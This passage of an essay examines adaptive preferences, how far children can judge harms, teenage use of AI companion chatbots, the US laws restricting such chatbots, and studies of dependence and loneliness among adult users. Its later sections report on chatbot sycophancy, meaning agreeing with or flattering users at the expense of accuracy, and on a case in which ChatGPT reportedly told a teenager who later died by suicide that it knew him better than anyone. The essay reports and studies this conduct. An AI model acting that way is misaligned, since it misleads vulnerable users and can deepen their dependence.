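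Nussbaum instead looks at what people prefer. She thinks some adaptation is welcome, as when a child gives up wanting to fly like a bird, and that only an account of justice and central human goods can separate such cases from the troubling ones. She offers a list of central capabilities, which are real opportunities to do and be things, such as being healthy or planning one's own life. When a society decides what it owes people, a habitual preference for going without an item on the list doesn't count, though an equally habitual preference for having it does. Nussbaum defends this with the example of educational videos made by the Self-Employed Women's Association, an Indian union. The videos encouraged women to see that they had more options, and most people would call that progress. Nobody would call it progress if the videos had taught women to hide in the house all day, so we must already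 think that economic independence is good for them.

The philosopher Serene Khader also defines adaptive preferences by their conflict with basic flourishing. On her account, people must also have formed them in bad conditions and be likely to give them up in better ones. She is careful not to assume too quickly what people prefer. As Begon reports, she points out that Sen's widows may have gone hungry because they cared more about feeding their children, or because well-fed children could look after them later, which would be a sensible response to terrible options.

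On Nussbaum's account, Jayamma's acceptance of her treatment is suspect whatever its cause, because she accepted a life without some of the central capabilities. Khader's account suggests judging her choice of work separately from any belief about what women deserve. Jayamma stayed at the kiln because the work was regular and she could bring her children, so choosing it probably served her flourishing better than anything else on offer. If she also believed that women deserved nothing better, only that belief could count as an adaptive preference.

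Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, objects that Nussbaum's account is disrespectful even though it doesn't coerce anyone. Nussbaum wants governments to guarantee opportunities and leave people free to ignore them, so a nun may still fast. But Terlazzo argues that when a state declares certain things necessary for a fully human life, it tells citizens who sincerely disagree that they are not authorities on their own good. Terlazzo thinks Khader's account has the same problem. Begon adds that Nussbaum's method looks circular, because people with reliable preferences are supposed to help draw up the list of opportunities, but their preferences count as reliable only if they already value what is on it.

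*Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully* (Terlazzo, 2016) instead locates the defect in people's options. On this view, any preference can be autonomous, provided that the person formed it with real and valuable alternatives available. Jayamma never had the chance to learn to mould bricks, so her acceptance of carrying them doesn't deserve full deference, and wouldn't even if she had loved the work. This judgment doesn't imply that she reasoned badly.

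The accounts differ most clearly over a woman at a fairer kiln who turns down training as a moulder because she likes walking in the open air with her friends. Terlazzo would defer to her. Colburn would too, unless the real explanation for her choice was hidden from her. Nussbaum would let her carry bricks, but if the woman saw no value in the chance to protect her health, Nussbaum would not treat that as evidence that the chance was unimportant. Terlazzo's account seems to handle this case best. But Terlazzo still has to say which alternatives are valuable, and that requires some account of what is good for people.

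Begon argues that some of the disagreement comes from using one term for two kinds of preference. Some preferences are a poor guide to a person's interests, and others are a poor guide to what she is entitled to. A widow who eats last for her children's sake may understand her interests perfectly, but her satisfaction doesn't show that she is owed less food. Entitlements also depend on what is possible. A villager in the sixteenth century and a widow in 1944 might have been equally hungry, and both would have been better off with more to eat, but Begon thinks only the widow was entitled to the health that people could reasonably expect by 1944. Jayamma's resignation may have been the best attitude open to her, but it isn't evidence of what her employers owed her.

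### Is adaptation a red herring?

In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, Dorsey (2018) argues that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are troubling, it can't be because the preferences are adaptive, so he thinks the debate has focused on the wrong thing. He takes no position on whether the examples are troubling.

This is easier to see if we keep the preference the same and change its history. Jayamma might have had a sister who grew up rich, with every career open to her, and who carried bricks on her head out of passion until her neck gave out at sixty. Anyone who thinks the work was bad for Jayamma's neck should think the same about her sister's. Similarly, the fox might settle for some figs lower down that are just as good as the grapes. His preference would be thoroughly adaptive, but he wouldn't have lost anything. Our concern seems to be how badly people end up, and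 we need an independent account of welfare to recognise that.

Colburn could reply that the sister chose her life for herself and Jayamma did not. This is a real difference but, as with manipulation, a loss of autonomy counts as a harm only on some theories of welfare.

A better reply is that adaptation affects how much a person's preferences count as evidence of how well off she is. If Jayamma would have accepted whatever job was open to her, her acceptance of this one is almost no evidence of how good it was, though it may have been good. The sister's enthusiasm is better evidence, because she could easily have stopped. This reply is compatible with Dorsey's conclusion, since it treats adaptation as a reason to look for other evidence and leaves open whether anything bad has happened.

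It also applies to far more people than just the poor. Someone born to great wealth may wrongly believe that he couldn't bear having less, though he would probably have been content if he had grown up with less. Able-bodied people have adapted to their bodies too, so their horror at the thought of losing a leg is not obviously better evidence of how bad that would be than the contentment of someone who has lost one.

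### The warning from disability

Disabled people often rate their lives much higher than other people expect. Health economists measure this by asking people to value a condition on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is full health, for instance by asking how many years of life they would give up to be cured. In *The Utility of Different Health States as Perceived by the General Public* (1978), David Sackett and George Torrance found that the public valued life on kidney dialysis at about 0.39, while dialysis patients valued it at about 0.56.

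The difference can be far larger. In *Quality of Life Following Spinal Cord Injury* (1994), Gerhart and colleagues asked emergency staff to imagine having a severe spinal cord injury. Only 18% thought they would be glad to be alive, compared with 92% of people who had such an injury. The injured respondents had all survived and been willing to take part, but this is unlikely to explain most of a difference of 74 percentage points.

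The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), as summarized by Begon, that we shouldn't dismiss these ratings as sour grapes. Barnes says that Nussbaum's approach treats a disability as the absence of a basic good such as physical health. On that view, a disabled person who prefers her life as it is prefers something worse, apparently because she can't have anything better, so her preference counts as adaptive. But being gay or being a woman can also make life harder, and we don't dismiss gay people who are glad to be gay. Barnes thinks we should distrust a preference when it comes from social wrongs, as with a woman who has grown used to an abusive husband. She sees a disability, like a person's sex or sexuality, as a fact about the person herself, so she thinks we should take disabled people at their word.

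Barnes is right that a theory is flawed if it can dismiss anyone who is happier than an observer expects. Her way of separating testimony we should believe from testimony we should discount is less convincing. If a child goes blind because her family could not afford enough food, her blindness is both a fact about her and the result of a social wrong. It is unclear why either description should decide whether to believe her at forty when she says her life is good.

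Begon thinks disabilities differ too much for a single answer. Deafness and blindness deprive people of central opportunities mostly because schools, workplaces and public life suit those who can see and hear. Barnes quotes Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, describing a world of touch that "breathes and throbs with life", and Begon sees no reason to think that using one's senses must mean using all five. Chronic pain and severe paralysis, by contrast, take away central opportunities in any society we can currently build. Begon would not let someone's satisfaction with such a life determine what other people are owed, but she stresses that this doesn't mean the person is irrational or wrong about her own interests.

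### When does adaptation remove the harm?

Adaptation removes a harm when it makes the person's life better, and hides it when it changes only what she expects or says. A man who loses his sight at forty and learns to use Braille and a cane can read and get about again. He rates his life higher than he did in his first year of blindness because it is better. Sen's widows said they were well but were still malnourished, which a doctor could have found by weighing them.

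Many cases lie in between, because people also adapt by ceasing to care about what they have lost. If a pianist goes deaf, loses interest in music and comes to love gardening just as much, a hedonist will say that she is no longer worse off. Someone who thinks music is good for people in its own right will ask whether gardening makes up for losing it. Surveys cannot settle that disagreement, though they can help to show whether she enjoys gardening as much as she claims.

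Dialysis patients do seem to be about as happy as they say. Riis and colleagues, in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005), had patients and healthy people record their moods repeatedly during ordinary life, and found no evidence that the patients were less happy. That makes it less likely that the patients had just lowered their standard for a good life. It doesn't make dialysis harmless, and the patients' own rating of 0.56 is well below full health. Unlike the fox, who denies that he has lost anything, these patients report a large loss, which is some reason to trust them about its size.

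People who became disabled as adults have also lived both lives, so they can make a comparison that Jayamma never could. When people have known only one life, it helps to see how they react to an alternative. Lila Datania, a vegetable seller who made films for the Self-Employed Women's Association, said that poor women who saw others like themselves working as health workers concluded that they could learn to do it too. If contentment disappears once a real alternative appears, it was probably hiding harm. Many deaf people, by contrast, know that others can hear and still insist that sign language is as valuable as speech. Neither reaction is conclusive, since viewers can learn new standards from a film as well as new facts.

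Some complaints would remain even if people adapted completely. Begon notes that few disabled people see exclusion and stigma as good parts of their lives. A wheelchair user who would not change places with anyone can still object to a town hall without a ramp.

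## How far can children and teenagers judge what harms them?

Children, like Jayamma, have usually known only one way of living, so their contentment can be hard to interpret. But their parents have a recognised right to overrule them, and nobody had that kind of authority over Jayamma. Children's standards are also still forming. Jayamma already had an outlook of her own, so we can ask what she would have thought of her job if she had known more, but a six-year-old's view of her childhood once she knows more will depend largely on who brings her up and how.

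### Who decides for a child?

The United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989) contains the most widely accepted rules for decisions about children. Article 3 makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration" whenever courts, legislatures or welfare institutions act on matters concerning children. Article 5 requires states to respect parents' right and duty to guide their child according to the child's "evolving capacities". Under Article 12, a child who can form her own views may express them on anything that affects her, and adults must give those views due weight according to her age and maturity.

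Suppose Tom's parents separate and a judge has to decide where he will live. If he is five and wants to live with whichever parent keeps the dog, his answer shows what he enjoys but little about where he will do well. If he is fifteen and wants to stay near his school and friends, losing them would be a large part of any harm the decision did him. At both ages, the judge has to look after his interests and can overrule his wishes. But she can hardly work out his interests at fifteen without asking him, so the right to be heard in Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child is partly a way to get evidence about what would harm a child.

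The Convention sets no ages for any of this, so adults still have to find out what children can judge, and when.

### What can children reliably report?

Young children can describe how they feel. James Varni and colleagues (2007) analysed questionnaires about health and daily life from 8,591 children aged five to sixteen, and concluded that even the five-year-olds could answer reliably if the questions suited their age.

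Weighing up a decision takes longer to learn. Lois Weithorn and Susan Campbell (1982) gave people aged 9, 14, 18 and 21 imaginary medical problems and asked them to choose treatments. The 14-year-olds reasoned about as well as the adults. The nine-year-olds understood less, though they tended to make similarly sensible choices. But it is easier to reason well in a calm interview than under temptation or peer pressure. Grace Icenogle and colleagues (2019) tested more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries and found that reasoning reached adult levels at about 16, while self-restraint and resistance to peer pressure kept developing after 18. So a 16-year-old might judge the risks of an app well and still be unable to stop using it late at night.

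When two people rate the same child's problems, they tend to agree little. Andres De Los Reyes and colleagues combined 341 studies of such ratings by parents, teachers, children and others. The average correlation was 0.28, according to *Psychometric properties of the Brief Problem Monitor (BPM) in children*. It was 0.30 for outward problems, such as aggression, and 0.25 for inward ones, such as anxiety. For parents and children alone, *Psychological Symptoms in Children with Radioulnar Synostosis* also gives 0.25 for inward problems. A correlation of 0.25 means that one person's rating accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other's. Agreement can be better in clinics, perhaps because families who have sought help have already talked about the problem. *Does parent–child agreement vary based on presenting problems?* reports correlations between 0.49 and 0.64 in a large British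 sample.

A child and a parent can give different reports without either being wrong, because a girl can be miserable at school and cheerful at home. Their reports can also agree without being accurate. The study of children with radioulnar synostosis, a forearm condition, found a correlation of 0.80 between children's and parents' reports, but cautions that the same family circumstances could have shaped both.

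Whether children or their parents report a harm more accurately seems to depend on the kind of harm. *Does Bullying Occur behind Closed Doors?* cites research suggesting that children report their own distress more accurately, while parents may be better at reporting outward behaviour. This makes sense, since a boy who lies awake worrying knows about it and his parents may not, but a boy who hits his brother may see nothing wrong with it. Parents' ratings also vary with their own state of mind. In a study of immigrant families in Canada, *Neighbourhood and family correlates of immigrant children's mental health*, distressed parents reported more problems in their children, but the children themselves did not. The parents' distress may have biased their judgement, or made them alert to problems their children would not admit.

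Like an adult, a 13-year-old can know she is lonely without knowing whether her phone, her new school or her parents' divorce is causing it.

### Asking the adult the child will become

If a child can't yet judge her upbringing, perhaps the adult she becomes can. Philosophers have developed this thought in two ways.

In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), Joel Feinberg argued that adults hold some of a child's rights in trust until she is old enough to use them. People can violate these rights before then. A baby can't walk, but anyone who cut off his legs would violate the right he will have as a man to walk down the street. Parents who never let their daughter learn to read wrong the woman who will want to choose a career, even if the girl is happy at eight. Feinberg judges the harm by which choices the child will have left, so his test doesn't depend on her opinion.

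The philosopher Claudia Mills objects that nobody can keep every option open for a child. A girl who trains as a gymnast for twenty hours a week misses a great deal, but she would never become an Olympic gymnast by trying a bit of everything instead. The test therefore works best for losses that rule out many kinds of life and are hard to reverse, such as illiteracy or addiction.

Rosemary Carter argued in *Justifying Paternalism* (1977) that consent can justify interfering with someone for her own good, even if she gives it only afterwards. A man who hated practising the piano at nine may be grateful at thirty that his father made him do it. Unlike Feinberg's test, Carter's respects the person's own judgment, but that judgment comes too late to guide the father, who has to guess what it will be. Gerald Dworkin described parental restrictions as a wager that the child will later see the point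 of them.

An upbringing can produce the approval that is later used to justify it. Suppose a sect teaches a girl that women shouldn't study, and at thirty she thanks her parents for keeping her out of school. If her thanks justify what they did, then parents are better justified the more thoroughly they indoctrinate a child.

Combining the two tests works better than ignoring all consent that an upbringing has influenced. Ignoring it would rule out the pianist's gratitude, since he loves music partly because his father made him practise. Later consent counts for more when the upbringing left the person able to withhold it. If the pianist could have given up music at eighteen and knows what else he might have done with those hours, his gratitude is fairly good evidence. The woman's gratitude is much weaker evidence, because her parents took away the education that might have led her to disagree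 with them. People's verdicts can change again at forty, though, and it isn't obvious that the latest one should always take priority.

### What do teenagers say about AI companions?

Companion chatbots are AI systems that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not a company designed them for that. Both tests are hard to apply to them because hardly anyone has grown up with them yet. A child who was 14 when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 turned 18 only in 2026.

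Estimates of how many teenagers use AI companions depend heavily on the question asked. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reports that 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had tried one by spring 2025. That survey defined companions as digital friends or characters "you can text or talk with whenever you want", and Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) points out that it counted general assistants such as ChatGPT. When the Pew Research Center asked the same age group about particular uses that autumn, only 12% said they had ever got emotional support or advice from a chatbot, and 16% had used one for casual conversation (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026, *How Teens Use and View AI*). Gallup later surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and 33% said they had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study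 Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*).

In March 2026, Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). Of those who used AI, 40% had practised conversations or social skills with it, and 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. The share who had discussed feelings or problems rose from 29% at ages 9 to 12 to 48% at 16 and 17. A quarter of those who had discussed their feelings agreed that AI sometimes understood them better than most people did. But only 5% of all the children surveyed would take a personal problem to a chatbot before a person. In most countries in the Gallup survey, young people were more likely to rate their AI companionship as medium than as high or low. So most of them seem to see a companion as one more source of support, though a minority rely on it heavily.

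Some also report signs of dependence, which is continued use that a person finds hard to stop or can't function well without. A fifth of the AI users in the Common Sense survey said it would be hard to give up AI for a month, as did 42% of daily users. Common Sense's own measure of dependency is higher, at 29%, but it includes everyone who said that AI sometimes understood them better than most people, and a child can feel understood by AI without being dependent on it.

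In the same survey, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. This can't show whether AI makes children lonely or lonely children turn to AI. Better evidence may come from a study by the psychologist Anne Maheux and her colleagues, which KJZZ's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) described before its publication. They followed pupils in one American state and found that those who used chatbots for companionship grew lonelier over time. Following the same children helps, but it doesn't rule out other causes, such as a falling-out with friends that led a child both to use a chatbot and to become lonelier.

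Maheux suggests that chatbots may relieve stress in the moment while keeping young people from learning to cope with it. If she is right, a girl who says her chatbot cheers her up may be telling the truth and still miss the harm, because she can't notice a skill she isn't developing. Under Feinberg's test, that would be a serious loss if it left her unable to form friendships as an adult. But taking the chatbot away could also close off options for some young people, such as a gay boy in a hostile household who has nobody else to ask. Carter's test won't settle the matter for years. Even then, adults' judgments may partly reflect what they got used to. Those who grew up with chatbot companions may find human friends tiresome, while those who grew up without them may find the idea creepy.

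Parents can't easily make up for the limits of a teenager's judgment. McClain and colleagues surveyed 1,458 pairs of teenagers and parents. While 64% of the teenagers said they used chatbots, only 51% of the parents said their teenager did, and another 28% weren't sure. Most parents (58%) were not OK with their child getting emotional support from a chatbot, so a teenager who does this has a good reason not to tell them.

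### What did the restrictions rest on?

Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. It cited news reports and questions from regulators about how such chat might affect teenagers even when content filters work. The company said it had also considered feedback from safety experts and parents, but did not mention asking teenagers.

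California's first companion-chatbot law, which took effect in January 2026, required companies to have procedures for conversations about suicide and to remind minors to take breaks. Legislators were responding to the suicides of several young users, according to The Decoder's *California passes first U.S. law regulating AI companion chatbots* (2025). One of them was Adam Raine, who died at 16 after long conversations about suicide with ChatGPT.

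In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law, which replaces California's chatbot rules for minors. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026), companies must assess the risks to children before they release a chatbot. By default, they must also switch off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and limit children to one hour at a stretch and two hours a day. Parents can change these settings.

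New York's law goes further. From January 2027, it bars companion chatbots from suggesting to anyone under 18 that they are human, have emotions or have a personal relationship with the user. The Indian Express' *How New York's proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* (2026) lists other banned features, including flattery, encouragement to keep secrets, and unprompted questions about feelings. The law doesn't define flattery. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted in *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026), told the Associated Press that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Supporters of the bill again cited alleged suicide cases, according to El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* (2026).

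These deaths are a strong reason to require crisis procedures. Suicide is irreversible, and being offered a helpline is a very small burden for a teenager, so legislators don't need to know exactly how often chatbots contribute to suicides. The deaths also give some support to the limits on memory. CBN's *After Teen's Death, California Passes 'Adam's Law' to Regulate AI Chatbots* reports that Adam's father told Congress ChatGPT had insisted it knew his son better than anyone else did. But a few terrible cases can't show that two hours a day is the right limit, or that a chatbot harms an ordinary 16-year-old by calling itself her friend. Findings like Maheux's address that question more directly, but they are still preliminary. Legislators can reasonably act before the evidence is complete, but this is easier to defend for a default that parents can change than for a ban that treats every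 minor alike.

California's law also fits the idea of evolving capacities better than New York's, whose restrictions apply equally to everyone under 18. California allows some exceptions to the memory rule from the age of 16, and its requirement that companies let parents block access altogether covers only children under 16.

It is harder to tell whether anyone consulted teenagers about these laws. The United States has signed the Convention but never ratified it, so Article 12 does not bind American legislators. News reports on the laws quote governors, sponsors, campaigners, an industry group and bereaved parents, but no teenagers. Some parents also felt excluded. Colorado passed its own chatbot law in May 2026, and *Colorado governor signs new regulations on AI chatbots for minors* (Colorado Politics, 2026) reports a complaint from Lori and Avery Schott, whose daughter died by suicide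 after using a chatbot. They said legislators had included technology companies but left out grieving families. Pew asked parents which uses of chatbots were acceptable, but asked teenagers mainly how they used chatbots and what they expected from AI.

Teenagers could have told legislators things that parents can't. In the 2026 Common Sense Media survey, 17% of the children who used chatbots said one had shown or told them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age. Only a third of that 17% had told a trusted adult the last time it happened.

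## Are people harmed by companion chatbots they say they value?

Adults can decide for themselves whether to use a companion chatbot, and many who use one say it is good for them. Suppose Martin, a widower of 61, says this about Rosa, the companion he talks to for an hour every evening. He might enjoy the conversations, want them, depend on them or be worse off because of them, and any of these could be true without the others.

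### What can a user report?

Martin is the best judge of whether he enjoys talking to Rosa, and he can usually tell whether he wants to. His behaviour is a useful check on the second, because someone who says he could easily do without the app may open it nine times a day. Addiction researchers call these liking and wanting, and distinguish them because people sometimes keep wanting something they like less and less, as many smokers do.

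Dependence is harder to report. Martin may believe he could stop, but he won't know until he tries. Dependence also isn't always harmful. A diabetic can't function without insulin and doesn't enjoy injecting it, but she is far better off with it.

Martin can't easily judge whether Rosa has made his life worse, because he doesn't know how he would have spent his evenings without her. He might have joined a choir, or he might have watched television alone.

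A user's praise for a companion chatbot doesn't settle whether it harms them. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of 123 users of Replika, a popular companion app. Those who rated their relationship with the chatbot more highly also showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. The researchers recruited participants from social media groups for chatbot users, so they were probably more enthusiastic than most users. But the result suggests that the users who praise a companion most may also find it hardest to give up.

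### Do companions ease loneliness?

In the short term, companion chatbots probably make people less lonely. According to Khazanah Research Institute's *AI Companionship I*, studies have found that a companion can relieve loneliness about as well as talking to another person. Fortune (2026) reports that loneliness also fell among nearly 1,000 older adults in New York who used a chatbot in a pilot programme. A fall like this is hard to interpret without a comparison group, because people tend to join such programmes when they are especially lonely, and some would have felt better anyway.

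*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports a survey of older people in Guangzhou, China. People who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't, especially if they had few human ties. But among users, those who were more emotionally dependent on the AI were lonelier, so it matters to distinguish use from dependence. Each person was surveyed only once, so the results can't show whether dependence made people lonely or lonely people became dependent.

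Experiments that last for weeks have found less benefit. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a trial in which 183 people spent at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with a companion or playing word games. On average, the chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, though a trial of this size could easily miss a small average benefit or harm. People who wanted more social contact were more likely to see the chatbot as humanlike, and people who saw it that way reported more effect on their dealings with family and friends.

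*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a much larger trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Over four weeks, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to conversations that were personal, non-personal or open-ended. The assignments made no significant difference to loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use of it. But people who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse on these measures, whichever group they were in.

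This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them. The researchers randomised the kind of chatbot and conversation, but participants decided how much to use it. Someone whose marriage is breaking down may spend longer with a chatbot and also be lonelier, even if the chatbot does him no harm. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether they would have been better off without one. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's companion paper, notes that each participant received $100 for completing the study. Some may have taken part for the money, whereas Martin talks to Rosa because he wants to.

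### Liking less and wanting more

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether liking and wanting diverge. In the year before the experiment, a third of their participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, mostly through general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

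The researchers found a pattern in the internal activity of a version of Meta's Llama model that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. By adding or subtracting this pattern in different amounts, they made five versions of the chatbot, from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer ones joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences of their own and showed interest in getting to know the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the five versions for four weeks. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday, about either emotional and personal topics or politics, and 89% completed the study. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked another 1,506 people to have one conversation and answer questions a month later, and 87% completed it.

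In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was only four points, because people had tired of the warm versions and got used to the cold ones. But people came to want the chatbots more. Each week, they said how sad they felt when conversations ended, and this sadness rose over the month, faster for the warm versions. People who had used a warm version were also about six points more interested in having an AI companion in future. The moderately warm version had the strongest effects, and it was fairly close in warmth to a typical model released in 2025.

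Kirk and colleagues also checked these answers against behaviour. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. They were twice as likely to do so as people who had talked to it only once.

The researchers classified 23.0% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they see as a signal of dependency forming. People's ratings go up and down for many reasons, so some participants would show this pattern by chance, and the 23.0% should not be read as the share who were becoming dependent. The comparison between the randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. When people used a warm version for emotional conversations instead of a cold one for political conversations, about one more showed it for every 11.

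Sadness at the end of a conversation also may not measure the kind of wanting that matters for addiction. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and people are also sad when a good holiday ends. The greater interest in future companions is better evidence, but neither measure shows that anyone had trouble stopping.

After a month, people who used the warm versions scored about the same on average as people who used the cold ones on standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social ties. For emotional health, the estimated difference was almost exactly zero, and an average difference of more than about a twentieth of a standard deviation is unlikely. But some people may have benefited while others were harmed, and ten minutes a day is much less than Martin's hour.

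The topic mattered slightly more. People who had discussed emotional topics ended the month with marginally worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional group's health was about the same as that of people who had talked to a chatbot only once, while the political group's was better. So talking about feelings may have done no damage but taken up time that people could have spent on something more useful. This explanation is tentative because Kirk and colleagues hadn't randomly assigned people to the one-conversation study or the month-long one.

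If it is right, users would find this harm very hard to notice. Martin could feel slightly better after each conversation, as participants with the warm versions did, and never learn that arguing with a chatbot about rail fares for a month would have helped him more.

### Can a chatbot make friends seem worse?

A chatbot might also harm people by changing what they expect from others. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five preregistered experiments on this with 3,075 people. The experiments focused on sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The sycophantic chatbot affirmed whatever view the user expressed, while a neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides.

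People said they wanted emotional support and reassurance about their strengths much more from someone close to them than from AI. But when another group discussed a personal problem with one of the chatbots, those who used the sycophantic one felt they had received more of both. In a third experiment, people who had just talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem, and were more inclined to feel they had already talked about it enough.

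In the main experiment, which lasted three weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot were assigned 12 conversations about situations in which agreement might be risky, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. About 84% of them completed all 12, and 90% of the group without a chatbot completed both of its surveys.

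People with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, a small difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. They didn't spend less time with other people or feel significantly less understood by them. But they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and the researchers' analysis suggests that this explains part of the lower satisfaction. After three weeks of instant agreement from Rosa, Martin may find his sister harder to talk to, even if she listens as well as she did in March.

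Like the people who wrote with biased autocomplete, these participants couldn't have told anyone what the chatbot had done to them. The researchers found the effect only by comparing the average answers of people with different chatbots. This shows how self-reports can reveal a harm that none of the people who gave them had noticed.

It isn't certain that this was a harm, however. A hedonist would ask whether people enjoyed their lives less overall. People felt better after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than after talking to the other two, and its effect on their emotional wellbeing over the three weeks did not differ from that of the other two. Some participants may also have been right to raise their standards. A woman whose husband never listens to her, for example, might learn from a chatbot what it is like to be listened to. The case for harm is stronger if people come to value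 their friends less because their friends disagree with them, since disagreement is part of what friends are for. The difference in satisfaction was also between people who used a sycophantic chatbot and people who used a neutral one, so it doesn't show that either group was less satisfied than it would have been without a chatbot.

In the last experiment, 500 people had brief conversations with all three chatbots, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they would most like to continue with. A majority, 54.6%, chose the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. These weren't the people who had used one chatbot for three weeks, so the two results together don't show that people prefer the chatbot that harms them. By the end of the three weeks, participants with the sycophantic chatbot had become almost as inclined to ask it for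 personal advice as to ask friends and family.

### What happens over a year?

A few weeks may be too short for serious harm or benefit to appear. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Of the 2,149 participants, 979 completed all four surveys (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). At any one time, between 26% and 30% used chatbots socially, for instance to chat regularly or to ask for advice about their lives.

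When people's social use of chatbots went up, they tended to report more loneliness in the next survey, four months later. Hedrih reports that people who felt more isolated also tended to use chatbots more afterwards. This suggests a vicious circle in which lonely people turn to chatbots, become lonelier and use them more.

When Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, they found that lonelier people went on to use chatbots more, and that people who used chatbots more went on to feel lonelier. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected later. So there is fairly consistent evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots, and much weaker evidence that chatbots then make them lonelier. Folk and Dunn call their analysis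 exploratory and urge caution.

Another problem is that fewer than half of the participants completed all four surveys. The study would understate the harm if people who became most absorbed in chatbots, or most isolated, were more likely to stop answering, and overstate it if the people who dropped out were those a chatbot had helped to make friends. As in Maheux's study of pupils, something else could also explain the results. Folk and Dunn asked about events such as breakups and house moves, but people can slowly drift away from their friends without any such event.

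### Is it really dependence?

Some researchers think claims of addiction go beyond the evidence. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a useful concept. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, notes that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots. Some researchers take their criteria from psychiatry's definitions of behavioural addictions, and others from work on problematic gaming or social media.

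Addiction criteria can mislead when applied to relationships. According to the review, researchers often look for salience, tolerance and withdrawal, which roughly mean that something dominates a person's thoughts, that they need more and more of it, and that they suffer without it. Someone who has just fallen in love could easily show all three. A high score on a questionnaire that uses these criteria may therefore show that a chatbot matters to someone without showing that it is bad for them.

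Heavy users may also have been different before they started. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Factors that did help explain loneliness included neuroticism, social network size and problematic use. This fits the Guangzhou survey, where use and dependence also had different relationships with loneliness. It is therefore hard to judge harm by hours of use, since an hour a day may comfort one person and help another avoid people.

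These are good reasons not to call heavy users addicts, but they don't show that the users are fine. People lost their houses to gambling long before psychiatrists had a diagnosis for it. And a chatbot can make someone worse off without addiction, by taking the place of something better. Kirk and colleagues think this displacement may describe their results better than addiction does. A Stanford researcher quoted in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* compares AI companionship to a "social snack", which eases loneliness without providing what people need in the long run. Whether the chatbot harms Martin in this way depends on whether he would otherwise have gone to the choir.

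A related dispute is whether users are really attached to chatbots. Psychologists usually look for four signs of attachment: wanting to be near someone, turning to them for comfort, feeling more confident in the world because of them, and distress at being parted from them. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School thinks users of AI companions show all four, according to the D3 Institute at Harvard. An earlier study of Replika, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), found that active users felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend and expected to mourn its loss more than that of any other technology.

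De Freitas thinks attachment to AI can give people security and make them more resilient, so he doesn't regard it as a problem in itself. But he worries that it gives a company power over them.

### What does it mean when users grieve?

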